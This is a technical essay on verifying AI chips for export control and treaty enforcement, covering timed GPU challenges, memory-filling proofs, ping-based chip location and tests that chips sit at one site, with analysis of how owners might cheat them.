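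Ivanov and colleagues ran the program 100 times without the self-modifying instruction. It took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. They then lengthened the loop from 428 instructions to 429 by adding one that does nothing. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, 0.0002 seconds over the deadline.

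The margin is 0.2 milliseconds, or 0.04% of the running time. Detecting one extra instruction in 428 is impressive. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that adding an instruction without detection is impossible, but 100 runs cannot show that. If the altered program met the deadline 3% of the time, about one in 20 series of 100 runs would still contain no run that met it.

The margin also applies to the weaker version, which lacks the self-modifying instruction. An A100 keeps recent instructions in a fast cache, so when an instruction changes, the GPU keeps running the old copy until it leaves the cache. Ivanov and colleagues therefore had to make the loop too long to fit in the cache, and the GPU spent much of its time waiting for instructions. Adding an inner loop brought the speed back up but made the result very slow to check.

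| Version of the program | Time on the GPU | Share of peak speed | Time to check on an AMD server |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 0.494 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Self-modifying code | 0.131 s | 75% | 10.0 s |
| Self-modifying code with inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s |

Even the quickest of these checks takes far longer than the GPU's own work. If 10,000 GPUs each received a different challenge, one such server would need about 60 hours to check half a second of computation from each. SAGE is therefore a poor way to count every chip in a data centre, though a verifier could use it on a small sample. The verifier would then have an unaltered program running on those GPUs, which a matrix test alone does not provide.

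### What SAGE takes for granted

SAGE's verifier is next to the GPU, and a message between them takes about half a microsecond. The verifier has the GPU's exact model and clock speed. The preprint assumes that the attacker has physical access to the machine but can't attack the chip itself and has no access to a faster GPU. If a machine has several GPUs, the verifier starts with the most powerful. In the conference version of *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) narrowed the threat to a remote attacker who can change only software, and they trusted the machine's owner to report the hardware correctly.

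In a chip inspection, the owner may try to cheat the test. The owner can raise the clock speed by 1%, which saves 4.9 milliseconds, more than the 3.6 milliseconds that the extra instruction added on average. The owner can also send the challenge to a faster GPU elsewhere. If that GPU finished in 0.4 seconds, the messages would have almost 0.1 seconds to travel. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the run until a remote GPU cannot make up for the network delay. But a long run works better for counting chips, so a verifier may need two separate tests.

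The conference paper is also more cautious about shortcuts than the preprint, which argues that nobody can optimise the program further because it runs at the GPU's peak speed. Running at peak speed shows only that the GPU cannot execute those instructions faster, and a shorter series of instructions might give the same answer. For example, shifting a binary number three places to the left and adding the original multiplies it by 9. Doing this twice multiplies it by 81, which a cheat could do in one step. SAGE alternates left shifts with right shifts, which discard digits and make the steps harder to combine. The conference paper acknowledges that some long sequences may still have shortcuts, and breaks them up with random memory reads. Gligor and Woo proved that certain polynomial calculations cannot be done faster on a simple model of a computer, and the conference paper suggests that their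 method might one day provide a proof for GPUs.

Most later work doesn't use timing. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) protects GPU programs by analysing their code before it runs. Chip makers have added attestation with keys in the hardware, and Intel (2026) offers a service that checks such attestations from Nvidia's H100 and B200. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) does use timing. A remote GPU records how long various operations take, and the verifier receives a summary of the timings with hashes of the program, its settings and the raw data. The verifier can check this without a GPU. The hashes show that nobody has changed the record since it was created, but an operator could have invented the timings, so a chip inspection would still need a fresh challenge and the verifier's own clock.

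### Filling the memory

An H200 computes at about the same speed as an H100, so a verifier cannot tell them apart with a matrix test. But the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. The verifier can test for this by filling the memory with data that the prover can neither compress nor quickly recreate, then asking timed questions about the data.

Suppose the verifier fills 130 GB of an H200's memory and then asks for a hash that depends on all of it. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so it needs about 27 milliseconds to read the data. An H100 would have to keep at least 50 GB somewhere else. If it fetched this from the host computer at 64 GB a second, a typical speed for that connection, it would need almost 0.8 seconds more, which is long enough to notice even across a network. The H100 could fetch the data faster from another GPU in the same server, so the verifier should fill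 all of the server's GPUs at once so that none has spare memory for another's data.

Sending the data to a large site takes too long. Ten thousand H200s would need 1.3 million gigabytes, which would take more than seven hours over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. The verifier would rather send a short seed and have each GPU generate its own data. But with an ordinary random number generator, the prover could recreate any part of the data almost instantly, and so would only need to store the seed.

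Research on secure erasure, which aims to prove that a device has overwritten everything in its memory, offers a solution. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), this work began with a protocol by Perito and Tsudik in 2010, and until 2019 every protocol assumed that the device could not communicate with a helper during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc et al., 2024) replaced this assumption with a deadline too short for a distant helper to answer, and described a way to generate data that are slow to recreate.

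In their method, each memory location n gets a label, which is a hash of its own number and the labels of several earlier locations:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)).

A prover that has discarded a label must recompute it from the earlier labels it depends on, first recomputing any of those that are also missing. With a suitable pattern of connections, this takes at least γ hashes for any label the verifier might request. If the prover can compute at most q hashes before the deadline, the verifier needs q < γ. The GPU can build the pattern in the same memory that the labels will occupy, so it needs little extra space.

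*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes how Amodo Design, an engineering firm, tried this on a server with H200s. The firm wants to prove that a data centre's memory contains only the verifier's data, so that no secret model can survive an inspection. Filling 130 GiB (about 140 GB) takes about 4.4 billion 32-byte labels. Most of the labels computed along the way are too easy to recreate, so the machine has to compute 9.1 trillion in all. At the 40.9 million hashes a second measured on the CPU, this would take about 61 hours.

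The firm then divided the memory into chunks and filled them in parallel. It assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which the CPU can compute 40,900 hashes, and chose chunks with γ = 65,536. From these tests, it estimates that wiping the main memory and GPU memory of a GB200 tray, a server with four newer Nvidia GPUs, would take about 43 minutes. A weekly wipe would use about 0.4% of the server's time. These figures are corrected because the first version of the post left out part of the security requirement.

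The margin for main memory is fairly small. A prover who can hash 1.6 times as fast as the firm's CPU, or whose deadline is 1.6 milliseconds, could compute 65,536 hashes in time. Increasing γ widens the margin but makes the wipe slower.

Disks are a bigger problem. When the firm filled a 1 TB drive, the speed dropped sharply after the first 12 GiB, and filling the whole drive took about an hour and a half. A GB200 system with 15 TB of storage might need more than a day. The firm cannot leave the disks out, because a solid-state drive can usually retrieve a single label in about a tenth of a millisecond, well within the deadline.

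A verifier that only wants to count GPUs can avoid wiping the disks by requiring the prover to read most of the memory for each answer. Even a drive that reads 14 GB a second would need more than nine seconds to read 130 GB. But the verifier would then have to generate all those labels itself, so it would need a few GPUs of its own and could check only a random sample of the prover's GPUs.

### How much a cheat can gain

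The table shows what various advantages would do to a claim of 10,000 chips, with the same 5% allowance for broken chips as before.

| Source of the advantage | Speed advantage a | Chips proved, of 10,000 claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Clock at 1.8 GHz where the verifier assumed 1.6 GHz | 1.13 | 8,440 |
| Strassen's method, used once | up to 1.14 | 8,310 |
| A test program that reaches only 75% of peak speed | up to 1.33 | 7,130 |
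| Hand-written code where the verifier assumed compiled code | 2.3 to 3.3 | 2,880 to 4,130 |
| B200s in place of H200s, matrix test | about 2.3 | 4,130 |
| B200s in place of H200s, memory test | 1.28 | 7,440 |

These advantages multiply. A prover with code that is 10% faster and a clock that is 10% higher has an a of 1.21.

Overclocking helps a cheat because a GPU under heavy load usually slows itself down to stay within its power limit. An owner who raises the limit and improves the cooling gets more work out of the same chip. The verifier can overclock some chips in its own laboratory to find the highest speed they can sustain, and then have honest operators use the same settings during the test. If everyone runs near the maximum, a cheat can gain little extra speed, and overclocking doesn't increase memory capacity.

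Better code is potentially a much more serious problem. Ivanov and colleagues found that their hand-written A100 program was about 230% faster than the same program after Nvidia's assembler had optimised it. That literally means 3.3 times as fast, though people often use the phrase to mean 2.3 times. Either way, a verifier who relied on the standard tools would have missed more than half of the chip's speed. The obvious remedy is to publish the test, pay for faster versions, and give the best one to every operator. The verifier should also compare the program's speed with the chip's theoretical peak. If the program reaches 99% of the peak, arranging the same instructions better can gain at most about 1%, and only a mathematical shortcut could make it much faster.

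A newer chip is the hardest substitute to deal with because it really is faster. By Nvidia's figures, a B200 does 8-bit matrix arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so about 4,130 B200s could pass a matrix test meant for 10,000 H200s. A memory test raises the number needed to 7,440, because a B200 has only 180 GB of memory. The verifier should run both tests together, with the matrix program reading its data from the memory it has filled. Otherwise, the prover could use different chips for each test. The memory test would help much less if the claimed chips were H100s, since a B200 has more than twice as much memory as an H100.

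Monfared and colleagues propose a way to recognise the model directly. Different GPU models round numbers in slightly different ways, so a fixed series of calculations leaves a pattern of small errors that is the same for every H100 but different for other models. The GPU uses this pattern to scramble the data in the memory test. (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), a separate project, uses timing patterns to recognise individual GPUs.)

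Monfared and colleagues compute the pattern from a fixed input, so a cheater who has run the calculation once on a genuine H100 can save the result and reuse it on any other hardware. Deriving the input from the verifier's seed would prevent this, although a newer GPU might still imitate the H100's rounding in software, at a somewhat slower speed. The researchers do not claim that the pattern securely ties the answer to the hardware, and another GPU of the same model would pass the check anyway.

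Detecting older GPUs requires the opposite approach, a calculation that only the newer model does quickly. For example, the H100's tensor cores multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers directly, while an A100 must first convert them to a longer format, which slows it down. A cheat could compensate by using more A100s, but the memory test limits how much each can contribute.

None of these tests can rule out a faster chip that the verifier doesn't know about. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's draft design for inspections between rival states, includes memory wiping but also requires guards and inspectors to monitor which devices enter the building. If the prover has declared the faster chips at other sites, the verifier can test every site at the same time, so that a B200 working on its own challenge cannot also compute the responses of two H200s.

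## Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Matrix and memory tests can show that the right kind of chip did the work, but not which country it was in. To check the country remotely, the verifier can time the chip's reply to a short message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby. This method is delay-based location verification, which many writers call ping-based, after the "ping" one computer sends another to see whether it answers.

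Brass and Aarne (2024), in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposed the method for export enforcement. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.) Their system relies on landmark servers, which are trusted servers at known places. They leave the cryptographic details open, but a typical exchange would run as follows:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
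2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. It converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The chip cannot sign the number before receiving it because the number is unpredictable. The chip also doesn't need its own clock, which its owner might tamper with.

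### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in ordinary glass fibre. In a round trip of t milliseconds the signal has to go out and come back, so at a speed of v kilometres per millisecond the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ vt/2.

One millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows 100 km in fibre and 150 km in a vacuum. Brass and Aarne write the fibre rule as D = 200 × T, where T is the one-way time in milliseconds, which is equivalent. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, multiplies the whole round-trip time, instead of half of it, by 200 or 300 km, so its distances are twice as long as they need to be.

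Only the 150 km figure is a strict limit. The 100 km figure assumes that the signal travels through ordinary fibre, but a cheat could use a faster link. Radio waves travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, and stock traders already use chains of microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey because they are faster than fibre. A chip with such a link could be 50% farther away than the fibre figure allows. Brass and Aarne suggest that switching the signal between fibre and radio might take as long as the time saved. That seems unlikely over long distances, since radio saves more than three milliseconds on a round trip to a chip 1,000 km away.

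### Three circles on a map

Each reply shows that the chip is inside a circle around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Suppose landmark B is 400 km east of landmark A, and landmark C is 300 km north of A. The chip's replies take 2.0 milliseconds to A, 3.0 to B and 2.8 to C. At 150 km per millisecond, the circles have radii of 300, 450 and 420 km. The table shows whether each of five places falls inside them.

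| Place, measured from A | Distance to A (km) | Distance to B (km) | Distance to C (km) | Could the chip be there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km east, 100 km north (declared site) | 180 | 269 | 250 | Yes |
| 150 km west, 150 km north | 212 | 570 | 212 | No, too far from B |
| 200 km east, 200 km south | 283 | 283 | 539 | No, too far from C |
| 350 km east, 250 km north | 430 | 255 | 354 | No, too far from A |
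| 50 km east, 50 km south | 71 | 354 | 354 | Yes |

The replies are consistent with the declared site, but also with the last place, 180 km away. The fibre rule would shrink the circles to 200, 300 and 280 km and exclude the last place, but the verifier would then be trusting that nobody used a faster link.

### Why a chip can look farther away but not nearer

An owner can lengthen the round trip by making the chip wait before it replies or by sending its messages along a roundabout route, which makes the circle of possible locations larger. But the owner cannot make the round trip shorter than the signal's travel time, because the chip cannot sign a number it has not received.

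This asymmetry protects a verifier who uses the delay only as an upper limit on distance, because the chip's true position stays inside every circle however long the chip waits to reply. Many older methods instead treat a long delay as evidence that a computer is far away, so an attacker can fool them by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others. Brass and Aarne cite 2010 experiments by Gill and colleagues, who moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

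Delay can still create doubt about the chip's location, since a large enough circle covers both the permitted country and the prohibited one. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) argues that an unusually large area would itself look suspicious. This is of limited help, because a bad connection has the same effect as a deliberate delay. Brass and Aarne's proposal to set a deadline is simpler. If the reply is too slow, for whatever reason, the owner has not shown that the chip is outside the prohibited country.

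For that purpose, the verifier needs only one landmark whose circle does not reach the prohibited country. A landmark 3,000 km from the nearest prohibited border could accept any reply within 20 milliseconds, which is plenty of time for a chip in the same region. The verifier would need small circles from several directions only to find the chip's exact position. Brass and Aarne therefore expect a few landmarks to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. They would put more in East Asia and Eastern Europe, in some places one for each large city. The worldwide total would be several dozen at most.

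### Where the border is close

The chip has less time to reply when the prohibited country is nearer. The first two distances in the table are Brass and Aarne's rough figures.

| Landmark | Place to exclude | Distance | Time limit at the speed of light | Time limit in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | about 100 km | 0.67 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | about 600 km | 4.0 ms | 6.0 ms |
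| Osaka, Japan | Shanghai, China | about 1,370 km | 9.1 ms | 13.7 ms |

Brass and Aarne give an example in which the chip is in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average round trip between data centres in the two cities is 9.33 milliseconds, so the fibre rule gives a circle with a radius of 933 km. They conclude that the chip is very unlikely to be in China, but the margin is small because the nearest corner of China, where it meets Russia and North Korea, is only about 960 km from Osaka. If the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the radius would be 1,400 km and the circle would include Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo, which the example deliberately omits, would solve the problem.

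In the second example, the buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai. The round trip to Osaka rises to 48.48 milliseconds and the radius to 4,848 km, so the verifier cannot rule out China and should investigate.

Location is much harder to verify in Gdańsk. A chip there might need more than 0.67 milliseconds to reply over the ordinary internet, so an honest owner could fail the test. A chip in Kaliningrad with a direct fibre line could reply in about a millisecond. Brass and Aarne estimate that renting an unused strand of fibre ("dark fibre") between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a smuggler with thousands of GPUs could afford.

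More landmarks near the border would help, and one inside the data centre would help most. If a chip replied to it within a tenth of a millisecond, the circle would have a radius of 15 km. But a landmark close to a cheat is easier to attack, and false times from a landmark can make a chip appear to be wherever the attacker wants. Brass and Aarne cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. A verifier who installs a landmark on the prover's premises would have to guard it, or at least check its readings against those of landmarks farther away.

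### What makes the circles too large

Real replies take longer than light needs for the trip, and every extra millisecond adds 150 km to the strict limit.

Part of the delay comes from signing the reply. The small security chip in an ordinary computer can take tens of milliseconds to produce a signature, and 20 milliseconds would add 3,000 km to the radius. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a cheat who found a way to sign faster could then keep the AI chip outside the calculated radius. A design document with no named author, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on Brass and Aarne's report and points out that most GPUs cannot run the network protocol themselves, so the server's CPU has to pass the messages on, which adds more delay.

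Messages also rarely take the shortest path. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York that goes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. They report a much worse case between Seoul and Shanghai, where the average round trip takes about 356 milliseconds. That is slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. From a round trip of 356 milliseconds, the verifier can't rule out any location on Earth, because light can travel to the farthest point, about 20,000 km away, and back in 133 milliseconds.

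Network congestion adds delays that change from moment to moment, so the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests sending about 20 pings and keeping the shortest time. Every reply sets a valid limit on the chip's distance, and the shortest gives the smallest circle in which the chip could be. If each ping has a one in ten chance of avoiding congestion, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will avoid it. Averaging the times would add the congestion delays back in. The document recommends repeating the test over hours or days before accusing anyone. Repeated tests can also reveal a sudden change in a chip's usual delay, which may mean that someone has moved it.

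However, repeating the measurement doesn't remove the delay caused by an indirect route. In experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne found that using the speed of light in a vacuum might make more than half of the honest chips fail. *AI Compute Governance* reports a similar difficulty with replies timed in September 2024 from Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres to a location in British Columbia. The distance limit for Microsoft's reached across the Pacific, though half of that distance comes from the missing factor of two.

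Calibration can make the circles smaller. The landmarks ping one another across known distances, which shows what distance usually goes with each delay. The unsigned document describes a method by Sheng and colleagues (2024) that draws a curve with about 95% of the observed distances below it. The other 5% are above it, so some computers are farther away than the curve allows even when nobody is cheating. Dark fibre makes this worse because, although the fibre rule still holds, it avoids the detours and queues that are built into the curve.

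Published accuracy figures mostly come from calibrated methods tested on honest machines. According to the same document, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located computers in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues achieved similar accuracy in the United States with 450. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km), and CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, gives about 50 miles (80 km). The foundation infers that the method can identify a chip's country almost perfectly. That is plausible for a chip far from any border, such as one in the middle of Australia, but not for one near a border, such as in Gdańsk, because half of all estimates are off by more than the median. Tests on honest machines also don't show how close a cheating machine could appear to be.

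### GPS and internet addresses

GPS is normally accurate to within a few metres, but it is hard to rely on when the verifier doesn't trust the chips' owner. A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, and the civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them. Brass and Aarne cite a demonstration in which researchers faked them with equipment costing about $200. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. The satellites' signals are also too weak to reach most chips inside a data centre, so the owner would have to install an antenna.

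Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their civilian navigation data, and the anonymous document suggests using the signed data as a supplement for sites near a border. A signature proves that the data came from a satellite, but a cheat could record the signals at the declared site and replay them to a receiver in another country. The receiver would then calculate the position of the recording antenna instead of its own.

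An internet (IP) address shows which network a message came from, and public databases list where those networks are. Anyone can defeat this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which forwards messages under its own address, or with a relay at the declared site. The address is still worth recording because it may expose a careless cheat, and the verifier can compare the reported route with the measured delay.

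Both methods depend on information that the prover can replace. A relay can change a message's address, but it can only lengthen the delay, because the message still has to travel the whole distance.

### The H100 demonstration and the cost estimates

The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small team of data-centre security experts demonstrated ping-based location on Nvidia's H100. Brass and Aarne had predicted that the H100's existing security features would probably be enough for this. The demonstration supports that prediction and suggests that a software update could add location checks to chips Nvidia has already sold. It is weaker evidence on security, which depends on what an owner with the machine in his possession could do to defeat the check. Nvidia has also developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's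 servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, says he doesn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia. Brass and Aarne estimate that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Their prices, which they call extremely tentative, are $1,500 to $3,000 to install each landmark and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those prices, forty landmarks would cost between $460,000 and $1.42 million over five years. The midpoint is $940,000, so slightly higher prices would push the total over $1 million. AI Frontiers mentions research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than 500 landmarks. Running 500 would cost $1 million to $3.25 million a year. Neither figure includes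 the investigators who would follow up failures, and they could easily cost more than the servers.

The most detailed comparison with other methods is in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report considered physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and three kinds of geolocation: GPS, network-based methods and pings. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

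They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and physical inspections would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not do better in any of them. However, all the scenarios come from one model, so any mistake in how it represents cheating would affect them all. Feldgoise himself told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections.

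The inspections are necessary because a chip that is switched off, such as one in storage, cannot reply. No reply would have come from Company-1's warehouse whether it held genuine servers or replicas. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) defines verification as obtaining information to determine with high confidence whether somebody has violated export controls. A missing reply falls well short of that standard, but it gives the verifier a reason to send an inspector.

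### The reply locates the key

The landmark times a signed reply, so it measures the distance to whatever holds the signing key. This is the distance to the chip only if the chip holds the key, as we have assumed so far.

Suppose an owner ships GPUs to a prohibited country and leaves a relay at the declared site. If the keys are still inside the GPUs, the relay cannot sign replies itself. It has to forward each random number to a GPU and wait for the signature. The reply therefore takes at least as long as a signal needs to travel to the GPU and back, so the delay still sets a strict limit on how far away the GPU can be.

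A relay becomes more dangerous if the verifier allows time for signing. Suppose honest chips take 50 milliseconds to sign, and the verifier subtracts 50 milliseconds from every reply. A chip that signs in 5 milliseconds gains 45 milliseconds and can be 6,750 km farther away than it appears.

Cryptographers solved this part of the problem long before anyone wanted to track GPUs. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), Stefan Brands and David Chaum moved the slow cryptography outside the timed part of the exchange. For an AI chip, their protocol would work like this:

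1. The chip picks a secret string of random bits and sends the landmark a commitment to it. The commitment, for example a hash of the string with some random padding, fixes the string without revealing it.
2. The landmark sends its own random bits one at a time. The chip immediately answers 1 if the landmark's bit differs from the corresponding secret bit, and 0 if they are the same. The landmark times every answer.
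3. When the timed part is over, the chip reveals its secret string and signs a record of all the bits that both sides sent.
4. The landmark checks the commitment, the answers and the signature, and calculates the distance from the times.

For example, if the secret string is 0110 and the landmark sends 1100, the chip answers 1010. Comparing two bits takes a chip a few billionths of a second, so the verifier no longer has to allow for the time a signature takes.

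To make a distant chip look close, a relay near the landmark has to answer before the chip's reply can reach it. It can guess each answer, with a one in two chance of being right. Or it can guess the landmark's bits beforehand, send the guesses to the chip and collect the answers early. But then the chip signs a record containing the guesses, and one wrong guess makes that record differ from the landmark's. Either way, the relay succeeds with probability 1/2^k over k bits, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

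Brands and Chaum sent single bits because their protocol was meant for short distances, where even the length of a message affects the timing. Over the internet, one small message can carry all the bits, and the verifier can repeat the exchange and keep the shortest time. The chip must use a new secret string each time, because a relay that has seen one exchange can work out the string from the landmark's bits and the chip's answers. If the chip reused the string, the relay could answer immediately.

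The protocol protects an honest prover and an honest verifier from an outsider who deceives both at once. In a chip inspection, however, the prover may cheat. If the owner could read the secret string out of the GPU before the timed part, they could send it to an accomplice near the landmark, who would answer quickly. The distant GPU would then sign the record later. The chip therefore has to keep the string as secret as its key, and do the comparison itself instead of leaving it to the server's CPU.

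Some later protocols discourage this kind of help by using the long-term key to generate the answers, so a prover who gives an accomplice everything needed to answer quickly also gives away the key. This would deter the owner of a contactless bank card, who doesn't want anyone else to be able to use it, but not a chip smuggler, who would benefit from an accomplice who could impersonate the chip indefinitely.

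No timing protocol can detect a copied key. An owner who extracted the keys from 10,000 GPUs could install them all in one cheap computer at the declared site, which would reply as quickly as the GPUs would have. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to a GPU might extract its key, and proposes recognising the GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead.

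## Showing that the chips are together

An operator can pass a plain timed challenge with chips that are far apart, without tampering with any keys. This is a larger gap than the one in timing a single chip's reply, where a copied key can deceive the verifier. The seed is a few dozen bytes long and the answers are small enough to send over an ordinary connection, so chips in another country can do the computation. Suppose an operator who declared 10,000 chips has moved 5,000 of them 8,000 km away. Forwarding the seed and returning the answers adds about 80 milliseconds over fibre, or 0.01% of a ten-minute test. The operator could also sell the 5,000 chips and rent others for ten minutes, which would cost about $2,500 at an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour. A correct total therefore shows how many chips the operator can use during the test, but not where they are.

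Monfared and colleagues argue that remote clusters cannot efficiently imitate a GPU's tensor cores, so the prover has to run their matrix test locally. This argument holds for a remote cluster of CPUs, but not for a remote H100, which has the same tensor cores as a local one. Elsewhere they accept that a prover may outsource work to GPUs of the same model. Accepting this is reasonable when detecting whether a GPU is busy, but not when counting the chips at a site.

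### Making every chip wait for the others

Reuel and colleagues suggested a proof of work that only chips at the same site could finish in time, but did not design one. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, so that distance slows them down. One possible design divides the test into rounds:

1. Each chip derives two matrices from the seed, its position on the list and a value left over from the previous round.
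2. It multiplies the matrices and hashes the product to get a 32-byte digest.
3. The chips combine all their digests into a single value, which each of them needs to start the next round.

To combine the digests, each chip can swap digests with a neighbour and hash the two together, then do the same with a chip from another pair, and so on. After 14 swaps, each chip's result can depend on the digests of 2^14 = 16,384 chips. If a swap inside one building takes 5 microseconds (a round figure for a fast network), the 14 swaps take 70 microseconds.

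The exchanges in a 1,000-round test would then take 0.07 seconds. If half the chips were 1,000 km away, at least one exchange in each round would have to travel that distance, which takes 5 milliseconds in fibre. Both halves can send at the same time, so the delay is 5 milliseconds per round, or 5 seconds over the whole test.

The verifier needs short rounds because a five-second delay is easy to detect in a one-second computation but not in a ten-minute one. On a ten-minute computation, an operator whose chips run 10% faster than the verifier assumed would save about 55 seconds, which is more than enough to hide the delay.

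### How short the rounds must be

A chip that performs 500 trillion operations a second takes 17.6 milliseconds to multiply two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. If each round consisted of one such product, the operator could still use a chip 1,000 km away by giving it less work. That chip would receive the combined value 5 milliseconds late and have to send its result 5 milliseconds early, which would leave it 7.6 milliseconds to compute.

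This stops working when a whole round is shorter than the one-way trip. A result has to cross the gap in every round, so the rounds can't average less than the time of a one-way trip, however fast the chips are. The table uses the speed of light in a vacuum, in case the operator has a radio link. It leaves out the time to generate the matrices and hash the product, which the verifier would have to measure.

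| Matrix size | Length of a round, with exchange | Greatest possible distance between chips | Share of the round spent on the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 × 16,384 | 17.7 ms | 5,300 km | 0.4% |
| 8,192 × 8,192 | 2.27 ms | 680 km | 3% |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.34 ms | 100 km | 20% |

With the middle size, ten minutes of computing covers about 273,000 rounds, and the exchanges add 19 seconds, so an honest operator finishes in 619 seconds. If some of the chips were 1,000 km away, signal travel alone would take about 910 seconds by radio or 1,360 seconds by fibre, and newer chips or better code would not shorten that time.

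With the same allowances as before for broken chips and a speed advantage of 1.10, the counting bound again gives about 8,640 chips, but these must now be within 680 km of one another.

The operator might make up digests for the distant chips to avoid waiting for the real ones. The verifier can catch this the same way as in a plain challenge, by requiring the final combined value before the deadline and then checking a random sample of the products used to compute it.

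The verifier must also put all the chips in one chain of rounds. If each chip had two independent chains, it could work on one while waiting for data for the other.

### Tying the group to a place

This test shows only that the chips are close to one another, so 10,000 chips in Shenzhen would pass it as easily as 10,000 in Singapore. To establish where the chips are, the verifier can include a landmark server near the declared site. The landmark releases a fresh random number only after receiving the previous round's combined value, and the chips need that number to continue. Each round then includes a trip to the landmark and back, so the distance rule for a single reply applies to the whole group. Rounds of 2.27 milliseconds would place the chips within 340 km of the landmark.

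The timed memory test in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* also guards against distant helpers. The verifier asks for one randomly chosen block of memory at a time, and a helper may do unlimited computation before and between the questions. Even then, a prover that has stored 90% of the blocks has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9^100) of passing 100 questions, plus a tiny chance from guessing.

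This is a mathematical proof, which the chain of matrix products still lacks, but it concerns the memory of small devices, not their computing power. The 1.3 million gigabytes needed to fill the memory of 10,000 H200s would fit on fewer than a hundred 15-terabyte drives. A cheat could ship the GPUs abroad and answer the memory questions using drives at the declared site. To count GPUs, the verifier would have to combine the memory questions with computation.

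### Sending too much for a long cable

A digest is so small that exchanging one tests only the delay between chips. The verifier could instead make the chips exchange whole matrix products, which would also test how much data the links can carry. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), links between GPUs in a data centre often carry over 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second. Inside a server, Nvidia's H100s can send data to one another at up to 450 gigabytes a second in each direction.

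Suppose each chip has to exchange a 1.07-gigabyte product with a randomly chosen partner. If 5,000 of the 10,000 chips are at another site, about half the pairs are split between the sites, so about 2,680 gigabytes must travel in each direction. The table uses an illustrative capacity of 30 terabits a second each way for a pair of long-distance fibres.

| Link | Speed each way | Time for one exchange | Time for 1,000 exchanges |
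|---|---|---|---|
| Within a server | 450 GB/s per chip | 2.4 ms | 2.4 seconds |
| Within a cluster | 50 GB/s per chip | 21 ms | 21 seconds |
| Between sites, one fibre pair | 3,750 GB/s shared | 0.72 s | 12 minutes |
| Between sites, one 400-gigabit line | 50 GB/s shared | 54 s | 15 hours |

The partners have to be random because the operator could otherwise keep most exchanges inside the same server. The products also have to depend on many chips' earlier results. Otherwise, a chip could recreate its partner's product from the seed alone in only 17.6 milliseconds, without ever receiving the data.

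The operator can get around the data limit by paying for more fibre. In this example, about 33 fully equipped fibre pairs would match the cluster's speed, which would be expensive, but a government could afford it. Spending more can't shorten the time light takes to travel 1,000 km. I would therefore rely on delay to limit distance, and use large exchanges mainly to make cheating more expensive.

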